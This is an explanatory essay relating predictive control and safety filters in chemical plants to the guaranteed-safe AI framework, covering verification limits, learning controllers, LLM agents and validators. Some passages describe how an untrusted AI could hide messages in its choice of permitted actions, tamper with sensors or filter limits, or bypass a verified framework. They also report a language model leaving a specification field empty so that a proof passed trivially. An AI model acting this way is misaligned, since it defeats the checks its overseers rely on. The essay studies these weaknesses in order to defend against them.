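| Certificate | Example | Variables | Guaranteed maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact iteration count | simulated nonlinear plant | 6 | 14 iterations |
| Exact count with timing | 29-gram drone | about 60 | 1.375 ms, near recorded states |
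| Bound from size alone | simulated waves | 1,040 | 2,079 iterations |
| Proved C code | simulated helicopter | 16 | 6,817 iterations |

The controllers that Shell described in the 1980s had up to 12 inputs and 12 outputs. With ten planned moves and ten forecast steps, the largest would have 240 variables in Wu and colleagues' formulation. Their formula gives a maximum of 928 iterations for that size, which a modern computer could finish well within a minute. Proving that the solver for a medium-sized linear controller will finish on time therefore looks achievable, provided that engineers accept soft output limits.

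The largest controller in Qin and Badgwell's survey, at an olefins plant, had 283 inputs and 603 outputs. On the same assumptions, its optimisation problem would have 8,860 variables and the bound would be about 6,700 iterations. Each iteration would involve solving equations in 2,830 planned inputs. At 100 billion operations a second, this step alone would take more than eight minutes over the full 6,700 iterations. The solver would probably need only a small fraction of those iterations, so a controller that works well every day could still fail to get a certificate.

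The ellipsoid method is much further from working at this scale, because its iteration count grows with the square of the number of variables. With 2,830 planned inputs and the other settings kept as they were for the helicopter, it would need about 160 million iterations. For a plant of this size, a small verified checker is a more realistic aim than a verified solver.

### Computer-checked proofs about the controller

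A computer can also check the proof that the controller keeps the plant safe. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe AI for CPS*, give the example of a car approaching a fixed obstacle. The car may brake at any time, but may accelerate only if it could still stop in time, allowing for its reaction time and the worst disturbance. Their proof system, KeYmaera X, checks a proof that the car never reaches the obstacle. No algorithm can find such proofs in every case, so engineers combine automatic search with manual work.

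KeYmaera X can also derive monitors from the model, each with its own proof of correctness. One monitor checks that the controller's action is among those covered by the proof, and another checks that the car's motion fits the equations. If the second check fails, the proof no longer applies to the car.

AI could take over much of the manual work. Ammann describes ARIA's plan for tools that let many AI agents write formal proofs in parallel, with a small trusted program to check them. To fund these tools, ARIA redirected £18 million that it had set aside for training AI models. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. Anyone who receives a proof also needs evidence that it applies to the system in use, since a proof about last year's software may not cover this year's.

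Ammann wants the tools to handle proofs that may be several orders of magnitude larger than any so far. The safety proof for the reactor is much smaller. With u = −0.25x, the next temperature is 0.95x + w. If |x| is at most 4 and |w| is at most 0.2, the next temperature is at most 0.95 × 4 + 0.2 = 4 in size, so the reactor stays between −4 and 4. A computer could check this almost instantly, but it could not check whether the growth factor is 1.2 or whether 0.2 covers every disturbance. The theorem would still be correct if the heat exchanger fouled, but it would no longer describe the plant.

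## Can the same guarantee be placed around a learning controller?

The proof that the reactor stays between −4 and 4 limits the effect each action may have but not how the controller chooses it. A neural network could therefore choose the actions if another module corrects the unsafe ones.

Such a module is useful because reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward, offers weak protection by itself. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* that the standard constrained version enforces limits only on average, which is typically not enough for engineering systems. A learner allowed to exceed the reactor's limit by 0.01 on average could exceed it by 5 in one step out of 500.

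### Correcting one action at a time

*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) places a predictive safety filter between the learner and the plant. At every step the learner proposes an action, and the filter looks for a backup plan that starts with this action, stays within the limits and ends in a terminal set. If such a plan exists, the filter passes the action on unchanged. Otherwise it applies the nearest action that has a backup plan. Some proposals for guaranteed-safe AI give a "gatekeeper" a similar job.

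Suppose the reactor is at 3.5 and the learner, which earns more reward for more heat, proposes u = 0.5. The predicted next temperature is 1.2 × 3.5 + 0.5 = 4.7, far below the limit of 8, so a check of only that temperature would allow the proposal. But if the disturbance then stayed at its worst value of 0.2, the temperature would rise to 4.84, then 5.01, and eventually above 8, even with full cooling.

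The filter instead requires the next forecast to lie between −3.8 and 3.8, which leaves room for a disturbance of 0.2 inside the guaranteed range. At a temperature of 3.5, this means 4.2 + u ≤ 3.8, so the permitted action nearest to the proposal is u = −0.4. The table shows what the filter does with the same proposal at other temperatures.

| Temperature | Forecast with u = 0.5 | Action applied | Next temperature |
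|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 2.7 to 3.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 0.2 | 3.6 to 4 |
| 3.5 | 4.7 | −0.4 | 3.6 to 4 |
| 4 | 5.3 | −1 | 3.6 to 4 |

Like the tightened limits earlier, this rule keeps the reactor between −4 and 4 at every later step. The proof doesn't depend on what the learner proposes, so the guarantee would still hold if the proposals came from a random number generator or a program trying to cause a runaway.

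Nobody can compute the whole safe range of a large plant in this way, so Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter searches for a backup plan while the plant runs. With u_L for the learner's proposal, z for the planned states and v for the planned inputs, it solves

```
minimise     ‖ u_L − v(0) ‖
subject to   z(0) = x
             z(i+1) = f( z(i), v(i) )            i = 0…N−1
             z(i), v(i) within tightened limits  i = 0…N−1
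             z(N) in the terminal set
```

This is an MPC problem whose only objective is to minimize the distance from the proposal, rather than to track a target or maximize profit. The designer needs to know a terminal set in advance, but it can be small because the plan has several steps to reach it.

The terminal set can also be looser than the one in the standard stability proof. Its backup controller must keep the plant within limits forever, but not necessarily within the terminal set, so there may be no new full-length plan at the next step. In that case the filter solves the problem again with a horizon one step shorter. This always works when the model is exact, because the rest of the previous plan is a solution. If full-length plans remain unavailable, the horizon shrinks to zero. The plant is then in the terminal set, and the backup controller takes over.

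When the model is uncertain, the filter tightens the limits, as tube MPC does. Under the resulting theorem, for any chosen amount of tightening there is a model error small enough for the filter to work. If the first optimization problem has a solution and the error stays that small with probability p, the plant stays within all its limits at all times with probability at least p. This guarantee covers the whole run, so it is much stronger than a separate probability for each step.

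A learner can then train on the real system without breaking its limits. Wabersich and Zeilinger simulated a pendulum that had to swing up to 180 degrees without passing 185. The filtered learner managed this after eight attempts, about 30 seconds of practice, with no violations, while the unfiltered policy broke the limits. However, the theorem does not specify how small the model error must be, and Wabersich and Zeilinger set the tightening for the pendulum using repeated random simulations rather than a derived bound.

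### Trust moves from the learner to the model

The filter's forecast has to be right. Suppose fouling has removed a fifth of the reactor's cooling and the filter still uses the old model. At 3.5 it changes the proposal to −0.4 as before, but the equipment delivers only −0.32. With a disturbance of 0.2, the next temperature is 4.08. Full cooling now lowers the temperature by 0.8 instead of 1, so the temperature rises to 4.096 at the following step even with no disturbance. Cooling alone can no longer bring it back down, and if the disturbance stays at zero, the temperature will pass 8 after another 21 steps.

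Such an error is more likely to matter when a learner always commands more heat. The reactor then stays between 3.6 and 4, at the edge of what the filter permits, so the plant's safety depends on the model at almost every step. A controller with a target temperature of 2 seldom needs the missing cooling.

In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) acknowledge that minor deviations from the assumptions can make the filter fail. They add a second optimisation with soft limits, which always has a solution and steers the plant back to states where the filter works. For example, if one unusually large disturbance took the unfouled reactor to 4.1, the original filter would have no certified action. Full cooling would still bring the temperature down to 3.92 if the next disturbance were zero, but no recovery method can help once the temperature is above 5.

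The proof also assumes that the learner can act on the plant only through the filter. It would not cover a learner that could edit the filter's limits or the temperature readings the filter receives. The filter does not guarantee product quality either, since a poor learner may let the reactor swing between −4 and 4 all day without breaking a limit.

### Filters in simulation

*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often filtered controllers broke their limits. The test systems included four connected water tanks, a standard laboratory process, and a cart that balances a pole. A conventional controller with random errors added, or an input that switched on and then off, stood in for an untrustworthy learner and supplied the proposed actions.

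The table compares Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter with a filter of the same mathematical form whose limits come from reinforcement learning instead of a plant model. It gives the share of time steps in which a limit was broken.

| Test | No filter | Model-based filter | Learned filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks, moderate errors | 41.02% | 0% | 0% |
| Tanks, large errors | 49.14% | 0% | 0% |
| Tanks, full input for 50 steps | 93.63% | 0% | 0% |
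| Pole, holding still, large errors | 78.67% | 0% | 0% |
| Pole, following a path, large errors | 23.31% | 68.08% | 0% |
| Pole, following a path, largest errors | 97.33% | no solution | 0% |

In one test of the pole, the model-based filter did worse than no filter. Yin and colleagues blame its limited horizon, which let it make small corrections until the system reached a state from which it could not recover. Another plausible cause is that the filter used a linear approximation of a nonlinear system. With an exact model and a valid terminal set, this failure cannot happen, because any action the filter accepts leaves a safe plan for the next step. The result therefore casts doubt on the model or the terminal set in this test, rather than on the theorem.

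The tests measure lost performance only as the total squared change to the proposed actions, which does not show how much production a real plant would lose. For the tanks with large errors, the total was 9.26 for the model-based filter and 25.27 for the learned one, so the filter with a good model interfered less.

The learned filter's perfect record also does not prove that it is safe. Yin and colleagues derive a certificate that would, but checking it requires a linear model of the plant, which the learned filter was meant to do without. The certificate also assumes that the filter's solver runs until it converges, whereas the learned version is designed to stop after a small number of iterations, such as ten.

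A filter can be simpler when there is an obvious safe fallback. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports zero violations on a simulated driving task with more than 40 measured quantities. Its filter simulates each proposed action and checks that the car could still stop. A chemical reactor often has no comparable safe state, because stopping the feed does not stop the reaction.

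### Learning the model

Another design keeps MPC as the controller but learns the plant model from operating data. Any proof then depends on the learned model's forecasts, so it needs a bound on the forecast error.

If engineers have a firm bound on the disturbance, they can use ordinary measurements to find a guaranteed range for an unknown model parameter. Suppose they know that the disturbance w never exceeds 0.2 in either direction, but they don't know the reactor's growth factor. At a temperature of 2, a disturbance of 0.2 shifts their estimate of the factor by 0.1. If one step at that temperature gives an estimate of 1.25, the true value is between 1.15 and 1.35. If another gives an estimate of 1.15, the true value is between 1.05 and 1.25. The factor must lie in both ranges, so it is between 1.15 and 1.25.

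The guaranteed range grows as the controller learns. After the first measurement, the controller is guaranteed to hold temperatures up to about 2.3. After the second, the limit rises to 3.2, and with the exact factor of 1.2 it would be 4. This deduction is as certain as the disturbance bound, provided that the factor stays constant. If the catalyst changes between the two measurements, the calculation may rule out the factor's true value.

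Statistical methods replace the hard range with a probable one. Wabersich and Zeilinger fit the pendulum's equations by Bayesian regression, which gives each prediction a best estimate and a spread. They forbid backup plans that pass through states where the spread is too wide. This is stricter than the confidence index in Aspen Target, which gradually phased out the neural network in unfamiliar conditions but still let the plant enter them. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) applies the idea to neural-network models that estimate their own uncertainty.

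In 2018, Wabersich and Zeilinger wrote that existing MPC schemes with learned models mostly lacked rigorous guarantees, were too cautious or worked only for narrow classes of systems. A designer can avoid part of the problem by using a learned model to predict profit and a fixed model, with a generous disturbance bound, to check that the plant stays within its limits. An error in the learned model then costs money but does not affect the guarantee.

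Bloor and colleagues describe a similar division of labour in process engineering, in which a reinforcement learner sets the production schedule and an MPC layer below it enforces the limits. In another scheme they describe, the learner updates the MPC model's parameters as the catalyst loses activity, so here the learner's mistakes do affect the MPC's forecast.

### Imitating the controller with a neural network

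A neural network can also replace the optimiser. Engineers solve the MPC problem offline for many plant states and train the network to reproduce the answers in a short, fixed time. A small average error does not guarantee safety, because the network may be badly wrong in a few important states.

The usual remedy is to treat the network's error as one more disturbance. If the network's output is always within 0.1 of the MPC input, a robust controller can reserve 0.1 of the reactor's input and plan for a total disturbance of 0.3 instead of 0.2. The guaranteed range then shrinks from 4 to 3. The designer must still show that the error never exceeds 0.1.

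*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) describes how early work checked the network's error by sampling. Engineers compared the network with MPC in random states, used Hoeffding's inequality to put an upper limit on the failure rate, and retrained the network on more data if that limit was too high. If the network stayed within its error bound in about 23,000 sampled states, they could say with 99% confidence that it exceeds the bound in fewer than 1% of all states. For a controller that acts once a minute, a 1% failure rate could still mean about 14 control actions a day outside the bound.

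Alsmeier and colleagues replace sampling with a bound that covers the gaps between training states:

error ≤ (L_MPC + L_NN) × d + e

Here d is the distance to the nearest training state, e is the largest error at the training states, and the two values of L limit how fast the outputs of MPC and the network can change with the state. Suppose L is 0.8 for the reactor's MPC and 1 for the network, and e is 0.01. To keep the error within 0.1, every temperature must be within 0.05 of a training state, which takes 60 training states for the range from −3 to 3. A plant with four such variables would need 60⁴, or about 13 million, and each further variable would multiply the number by 60.

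Their example is a simulated stirred-tank reactor with four states, in which the network reproduced the original controller's behaviour with less computation. The certificate has conditions that are hard to check. The control law of a nonlinear plant can jump, so the nearest training state must lie on the same side of any jump. Engineers may have to estimate L numerically, and they choose the spacing of the training states partly by trial and error. Even then, the theorem excludes a set of states that the plant has zero probability of hitting.

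Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026), in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, use a few convex optimisations to repair the network's plan so that it satisfies the plant's equations and limits. They then bound how far the repaired plan's objective value is above the minimum. If this bound holds everywhere in a suitable region, the controller is recursively feasible and the plant settles near its target.

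Part of the bound comes from sampling. In Wang and colleagues' example, a system of two water tanks, about 840 samples per region are enough to show with 99% confidence that the bound holds for at least 99% of starting states. They state that this does not by itself establish stability, because the remaining 1% may matter.

In the reactor, for example, a network might imitate a safe controller perfectly except between 3.95 and 4, where it cools too little. That band is only 0.6% of the range from −4 to 4, so the network could easily pass random testing. But a controller that pushes the reactor toward higher temperatures would keep bringing it into that band.

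### Four years on a distillation column

Reinforcement learning already controls a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Japan, formerly owned by JSR. It does so without a mathematical proof of safety. The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Conventional controllers could not keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible, so operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes.

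Yokogawa developed the learning algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The company reported that the system controlled the column for 35 days in a row, from 17 January to 21 February 2022 (Yokogawa, 2022). All the product met its specification. ENEOS had set a minimum of 30 days entirely under AI control, according to *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* in Chemical Processing. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS had formally adopted the system after almost a year of field testing.

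*How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article in Control Global, reports that the system has run for more than four years without problems caused by the model. Over the first year, it coped with seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C and used about 40% less steam than when operators moved the valves by hand. That comparison does not show that reinforcement learning would beat a well-designed predictive controller.

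The safeguards came in stages:

- The learner trained on a simulator, and engineers compared its behaviour with past and live plant data. If they could not explain an action, they sent the model back for more training.
- For six months, operators reviewed each recommendation and entered the ones they accepted by hand.
- In automatic operation, fixed rules limit the learner's actions. The plant's alarms and interlocks remain active, and operators can switch the learner off.

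The fixed rules act as a simple safety filter, but the companies' accounts describe no backup plan, invariant set or disturbance bound behind them. The companies base their case for safety on testing, experienced judgement and independent protection. As Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS put it, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

Four years without a failure is good evidence that the system is useful but weak evidence that dangerous failures are rare. If failures occur at a constant rate, we can be 95% confident only that they happen less than about once every 16 months. The safety standard lets plants assume a rate of one dangerous failure in about 11 years for ordinary control. ENEOS would need about 34 years without a failure to support that rate with the same confidence.

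### Language-model agents in the control room

Suppliers are now adding AI agents to the software that plant staff use. In September 2026, Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* announced four agents that look for anomalies before the usual alarms sound and help staff resolve them. In December, *Emerson adds AI agents to engineering, production software* (Cassels, 2026) reported that Emerson was adding agent features from AspenTech's AI platform to its chemical process software.

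In other announcements, companies promise more autonomy. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) names the petrochemical company Borouge International as the customer. In China, PR Newswire's *中控技术TPT获人民日报报道 赋能京博石化迈向AI驱动自主运行* (2026) describes Jingbo Petrochemical as moving towards autonomous operation with a large time-series model from SUPCON. These announcements show where the market is heading, but they are not evidence of how often an agent makes a dangerous mistake.

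Researchers have begun to measure this in simulation. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) treat the language model as a planner that may propose recovery actions after a fault, while a separate validator checks each action before it reaches the plant. *OperAItor* tests several validators on its simulated reactor and distillation column in 20 fault scenarios, such as a failed pump, a leaking drum or a loss of cooling.

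One validator calls the same language model a second time to judge the proposal. Another applies fixed rules that require the agent to cite real plant data, name the hazard, have authority for the action and follow the operating procedure. A third simulates the next 30 minutes with and without the action.

| Arrangement | Plant stops in 20 scenarios |
|---|---|
| No agent | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, no validator | 13 |
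| Llama 3.2 3B, judged by the same model | 15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fixed rules | 7 |
| Three other models, with validators | 5 to 8 |

Having the weakest model check itself was worse than having no check, while fixed rules nearly halved the number of stops. With the other three models, agents and validators together saved $209,000 to $265,000 of the $399,000 that the faults would otherwise have cost. About 90% of that loss is an assumed charge of $20,000 per stop, so the dollar figures mostly reflect the number of stops. All four language models were small, and larger ones might need less correction.

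None of the validators gives a guarantee like the predictive safety filter's. The fixed rules do not predict what an action will do. The simulation does, but it has no terminal set, so it can approve an action that makes a violation unavoidable after the 30-minute forecast ends. The forecasts also used an exact copy of the plant, which no real control room has.

A validator cannot create a safe action where none exists. In four of the scenarios, all with a loss of condenser cooling, none of the single actions that *OperAItor* evaluated could save the run. The agents had no authority to bypass the 11 independent safety functions, which could still stop the plant.

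## How much of the guaranteed-safe AI definition does predictive control already meet?

A predictive controller with a robust feasibility proof meets most of the definition of guaranteed-safe AI if the safety specification is a short list of numerical limits. Ordinary industrial MPC does not, because nobody has proved a bound on how often it will break its output limits.

### Matching the parts

Dalrymple and colleagues formally define a guaranteed-safe AI system as having four components. A policy chooses each action from past observations. A world model gives, for each state and action, a set of probability distributions over what could happen next. A safety specification gives every combination of policy and world model a score between 0 and 1, and a verifier computes or estimates that score. The system qualifies if the score lies in a permitted range.

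The reactor with a tube controller fits this form. The controller is the policy, and the world model is x(next) = 1.2x + u + w with |w| ≤ 0.2. The model assigns no probabilities to the values of w, so it allows any distribution of w between −0.2 and 0.2. The score can be the lowest probability, over all those distributions, that the temperature stays between −8 and 8 forever. The feasibility proof shows that this score is 1.

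| Guaranteed-safe AI | Provable MPC | Ordinary industrial MPC |
|---|---|---|
| World model | plant model and disturbance bound | fitted model with no bound on its error |
| Safety specification | hard constraints | hard input limits, soft output limits |
| Verifier | feasibility proof | simulations and commissioning tests |
| Backup system | terminal action | basic loops, operators and the trip |

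Predictive control matches the definition least closely on the backup system. Dalrymple and colleagues want a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state after the main AI has been disabled. They point out that switching off a self-driving car's controller on the road would be unsafe. MPC's terminal action uses the same computer, sensors and valves as the optimiser, so it doesn't help if one of them fails. A chemical plant's separate trip system comes closer to the backup they describe than anything inside MPC.

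Under the definition, the specification should also express society's criteria for acceptable risk, but engineers choose a plant's operating limits and operators change them during a shift. Society's view has more influence on the target accident rate, which determines how reliable the trip must be. The world model should cover every effect relevant to the specification. Even for a single temperature limit, those effects include fouled heat exchangers, stuck valves and false readings, which a bound on ordinary disturbances may leave out.

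Provable MPC puts limits in the constraints and profit in the objective, a separation the framework also needs. Dalrymple and colleagues require that an AI system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it has no reason to keep pushing for more. A controller can completely satisfy a temperature limit, but profit has no end point. Soft constraints weaken the separation because a large enough profit can outweigh the penalty for a violation.

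### Placing MPC on the three scales

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety each would provide if it worked. They do not rate predictive control, so the placements below are judgements based on their descriptions of each level.

| Scale | Provable MPC | Ordinary industrial MPC |
|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 3 | between 1 and 3 |
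| Safety specification (0 to 7) | 3 | 3 |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 9 or 10 | 1 to 3 |

A Level 1 world model is a trained black-box simulator. Level 3 is a probabilistic causal model that human experts have fully audited, and Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound simplification of physical laws. The model in provable MPC belongs at Level 3, because engineers can inspect every equation and question every bound. Dalrymple and colleagues put hand-built models, such as those for aircraft controllers, at Level 4 or 5. But a plant model usually contains reaction rates and heat-transfer coefficients that were fitted to data rather than derived from fundamental physics.

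The usual industrial model has some Level 3 qualities. Engineers change the inputs and observe the effects, so the model describes causes rather than correlations, and they check whether its numbers are plausible. It falls short of Level 3 because it makes a single forecast and doesn't account for uncertainty. A controller whose model is mostly a neural network is closer to Level 1.

Both kinds of MPC have a Level 3 specification: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to state formally. Level 6 would cover safety comprehensively, and Level 7 would include everything people might want in any situation. Adding another hundred temperature limits would not raise the level, and soft limits do not lower it, because the scale rates what the specification expresses rather than how strictly the controller enforces it.

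The two differ most in the verifier. Engineers usually test an industrial controller in simulations they choose themselves, which is Level 1, or Level 3 if they vary the conditions systematically and at random. Dalrymple and colleagues consider Level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which can be zero. Level 10 also requires a proof that people can read and check, as they can for the reactor. A large plant's terminal set might need thousands of inequalities, which only a computer could check, so its proof would be at Level 9.

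A high level on one scale cannot make up for a low level on another. For example, if the reactor's heat exchanger fouls, the Level 10 proof still applies only to the clean reactor.

### Approving an AI for a limited time

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) expects formal guarantees about AI in the physical world to cover only approximations of its behaviour, and only for short periods. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to use short periods by letting an AI system run for a limited time. If the verifier had not approved it again by the end of that time, operations would shut down or switch to a safe mode.

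With one extra condition, this proposal has the same structure as recursive feasibility:

1. Before each approval, the verifier proves that the AI will stay within the limits until the approval expires. It also proves that the system will then be in a state that the safe mode can handle.
2. Before the approval expires, the verifier tries to prove the same two things for the next period.
3. If it succeeds, the AI continues. If it fails, the safe mode takes over and keeps the system within the limits from then on.
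4. By induction, the system always stays within the limits, although no single approval lasts long.

The safe mode serves as the terminal action, and the states it can handle form the terminal set. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a backup that can reach a safe state, but they do not explicitly make approval depend on the system's final state, and the argument fails without that condition.

Suppose the reactor is at 3 and an AI asks to apply full heating for two one-minute steps. The temperature could reach at most 6.96, so a verifier that checks only the limit of 8 would approve the request. But the temperature would end at 6.08 or higher, and above 6 it keeps rising even with full cooling and the most favourable disturbance, so ordinary cooling could not serve as a safe mode when the approval expires. A verifier that also requires the temperature to end between −4 and 4 would reject the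 request. It could instead approve two steps at u = −0.35, which would leave the temperature no higher than 3.99.

Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, describes a design of this kind in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). An advanced controller runs only while a more conservative one could still return the system to safety. A monitor checks at least two steps ahead and switches to the conservative controller before the system leaves the region from which that controller can recover it. The design is close to the predictive safety filter and answers the objection that short guarantees are useless.

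Two practical problems remain. A shorter period is easier to verify, but it gives the verifier less time to finish, much as an optimiser must return a plan before the next control step. The system also needs a state from which it can recover. A reactor can cool down, but switching an AI system to a safe mode can't undo the harm if it has already leaked a file or published a recipe for a toxin.

### One wrong minute in a million

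The proof also depends on the world model staying right. By the formula that Dalrymple and colleagues give, it stays right for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the largest chance of an error at any step. A year has 525,600 minutes, so if ε is one in a million per minute, the result is

0.999999^525,600 ≈ e^(−0.5256) ≈ 0.59

| Chance per minute that the model is wrong | Confidence after a day | After a year | After ten years |
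|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 99.86% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.99% | 95% | 59% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.999% | 99.5% | 95% |

For 99% confidence after a year, ε would have to be about one in 52 million. Engineers would need about 300 years of independent, error-free readings, taken once a minute, to support that figure at 95% confidence with data alone.

An AI service could also take far more actions than a plant controller. If it took a million actions a minute, and the model had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong about each, confidence that the model had been right about all of them would fall to 59% in 32 seconds.

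The formula requires the chance of error to stay below ε regardless of what has happened before. If engineers know only that each minute, taken by itself, has at most a one-in-a-million chance of error, the guaranteed chance of a year without error drops to 1 − 0.5256, or about 47%.

The true figure could also be much higher, because errors tend to come in runs. Suppose the model is wrong for one minute in a million on average, but each error lasts a whole day. Errors then start only about once in 2,700 years, and the chance of a year without one is 99.96%. But long errors are more dangerous. With the reactor temperature at 4, a disturbance of 0.25 would usually do no harm if it lasted a minute, but would push the temperature past 8 if it lasted 16 minutes. The formula counts every model error as a possible accident, regardless of how long it lasts.

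Approving the AI one day at a time does not by itself improve the yearly figure, since 365 days at 99.86% each still give 59%. Any improvement has to come from detecting errors. If a monitor caught 99 out of 100 model errors in time for a working backup to take over, the rate of uncaught errors would be one in 100 million, and confidence after a year would be 99.5%. This assumes the backup does not depend on the part of the model that was wrong.

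### Where a chemical plant is the easier case

Dalrymple's original 2024 programme thesis for ARIA listed criteria for a good early application: experts should already understand the process and be able to measure it, small differences in its starting state should not make it unpredictable, and there should be an existing controller to compare with. Chemical plants fit this description well. Ammann likewise recommends the approach for electricity grids and supply chains but considers it unpromising for chatbots. MPC is therefore a precedent mainly for applications that the framework's supporters already consider suitable.

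Even the olefins plant with 603 outputs has a fixed list of quantities to keep within limits. Advice from an AI has no such list, because its effects depend on who reads it and what they do next. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the AI to be safe for each of them. This set works like a disturbance bound, so the wider it is, the less can be guaranteed. If the bound in the reactor rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the highest temperature the controller can guarantee falls from 4 to 1.5. Above about 0.83, no guaranteed range exists. A model that allowed for everything people might do could similarly leave the verifier with nothing it can approve.

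People and AI systems can look for gaps in a proof, unlike disturbances such as weather and feed quality. A robust proof already covers an opponent who controls w but must keep it within 0.2. But a real opponent could falsify the thermometer reading or change the limit in the software. Past failure rates would then be a poor guide to the risk, because an attacker can choose the worst moment and disable several layers of protection at once.

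An untrusted AI could also hide a message in its choice among permitted actions. If it could choose among 1,000 distinguishable valve settings each minute, it could send about ten bits a minute without breaking a limit. Ammann proposes requiring proof that a solution is the only correct one, so that the AI can only give that solution or refuse. Many MPC problems have only one best solution, because they are quadratic programs with a positive weight on every input change. A safety filter still leaves the AI a choice, since it accepts any safe action.

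A false assumption about the environment can cause harm even without an attacker. Suppose developers test an AI agent's hacking skills in what they believe is an isolated simulation, but a misconfiguration has connected it to the internet. A proof that the agent's actions are harmless inside the simulation would still be correct, but it would not cover their effects on real systems.

Numerical limits also avoid the problem of defining harm. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition in which an event causes harm if its outcome is worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better one. For example, a medical AI might recommend a drug that relieves half of a patient's pain when another would have relieved all of it. This is harm if the default is full relief, but not if the default is no treatment. No instrument can measure the right default or what would have happened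 with the other drug, whereas a thermometer can show whether a reactor is above its temperature limit. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that their definition would be very difficult to apply in a complex world model.

A measurable substitute for harm may fail once a powerful AI optimises against it. Plants already have a mild form of this problem, because MPC moves the process towards its limits. If a limit is set slightly too high, the optimiser may keep the plant between the correct limit and the one that was set.

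### Limits on actions instead of outcomes

MPC can stay within its input limits whatever the plant does, because software sets the inputs. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove a similar guarantee for an AI agent. They verified the core of PocketFlow, a small software framework that carries out the actions a language model requests. Their proof assumes the model may make any request, so it does not depend on the model's abilities or intentions.

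The framework accepts four kinds of action. It reads files only inside a chosen folder, calls only tools on an approved list, and stops after a set number of steps, whatever the model outputs. Moon and Varshney wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They compare the result to a pressure relief valve, which opens at its set pressure whatever caused the pressure to rise.

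This guarantee needs a model of the framework but not of the wider world. On the 2024 paper's world-model scale, it comes close to Level 5, the top level, for specifications that hold in every possible world. Yet we learn less about outcomes from it than from the reactor's Level 3 model. The limit |u| ≤ 1 also holds in every possible world, but with the reactor at 7, every permitted input leads to a runaway. Similarly, an agent allowed to read a confidential file and send messages could leak the file in two permitted actions.

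The guarantee also requires that the agent can affect the world only through the verified framework. An agent with direct access to the operating system could bypass the framework, and an approved tool that can run any command would leave the limits with almost no effect. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend adding a sandbox, which isolates the agent's program from the rest of the computer. They exclude properties such as truthfulness from the guarantee because these depend on what the model's words mean.

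Moon and Varshney had language models write the specifications and proofs for two example agents, and Dafny checked each path through the software in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. But one agent had effects that were missing from the template for the safety property. When the language model could see the agent's code, it left the relevant field of the template empty. The property then did not cover the agent's real effects, so it was trivially true, and the specification passed every automatic check. In a plant, the equivalent would be a proof that no temperature exceeds its limit when the list of temperatures is empty.

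### What critics and supporters dispute

Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the world. Engineers formally verified software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but they did not prove that the landing would be safe. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software failures, so verifying the software would not address the other 80%. Similarly, a proof about an MPC solver does not establish how the heat exchanger will behave.

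Ammann accepts that every guarantee is relative to a model, but argues that the model can be cautious instead of exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 can be right without predicting the exact temperature. This also answers much of Dickson's objection that nobody can measure the starting state of the world in enough detail. Tube MPC supports Ammann's argument, because its guarantee still holds when the thermometer reading is off by up to 0.1, although the reactor's guaranteed maximum falls from 4 to 3.3.

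The disagreement is sharper over biology. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Ammann proposes a narrower test, checking whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. If none could, the virus could not infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, much as a wide disturbance bound reduces a chemical plant's output. Ammann admits that a full screening system is beyond current capabilities.

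In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that with a world model, someone must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time analysing specific threats directly. He also considers the weights of a large AI model far too complex to verify. Ammann largely agrees about the weights, but replies that guaranteed-safe AI would instead check the system's outputs against a world model. Safety filters show that this can work when the world model is simple.

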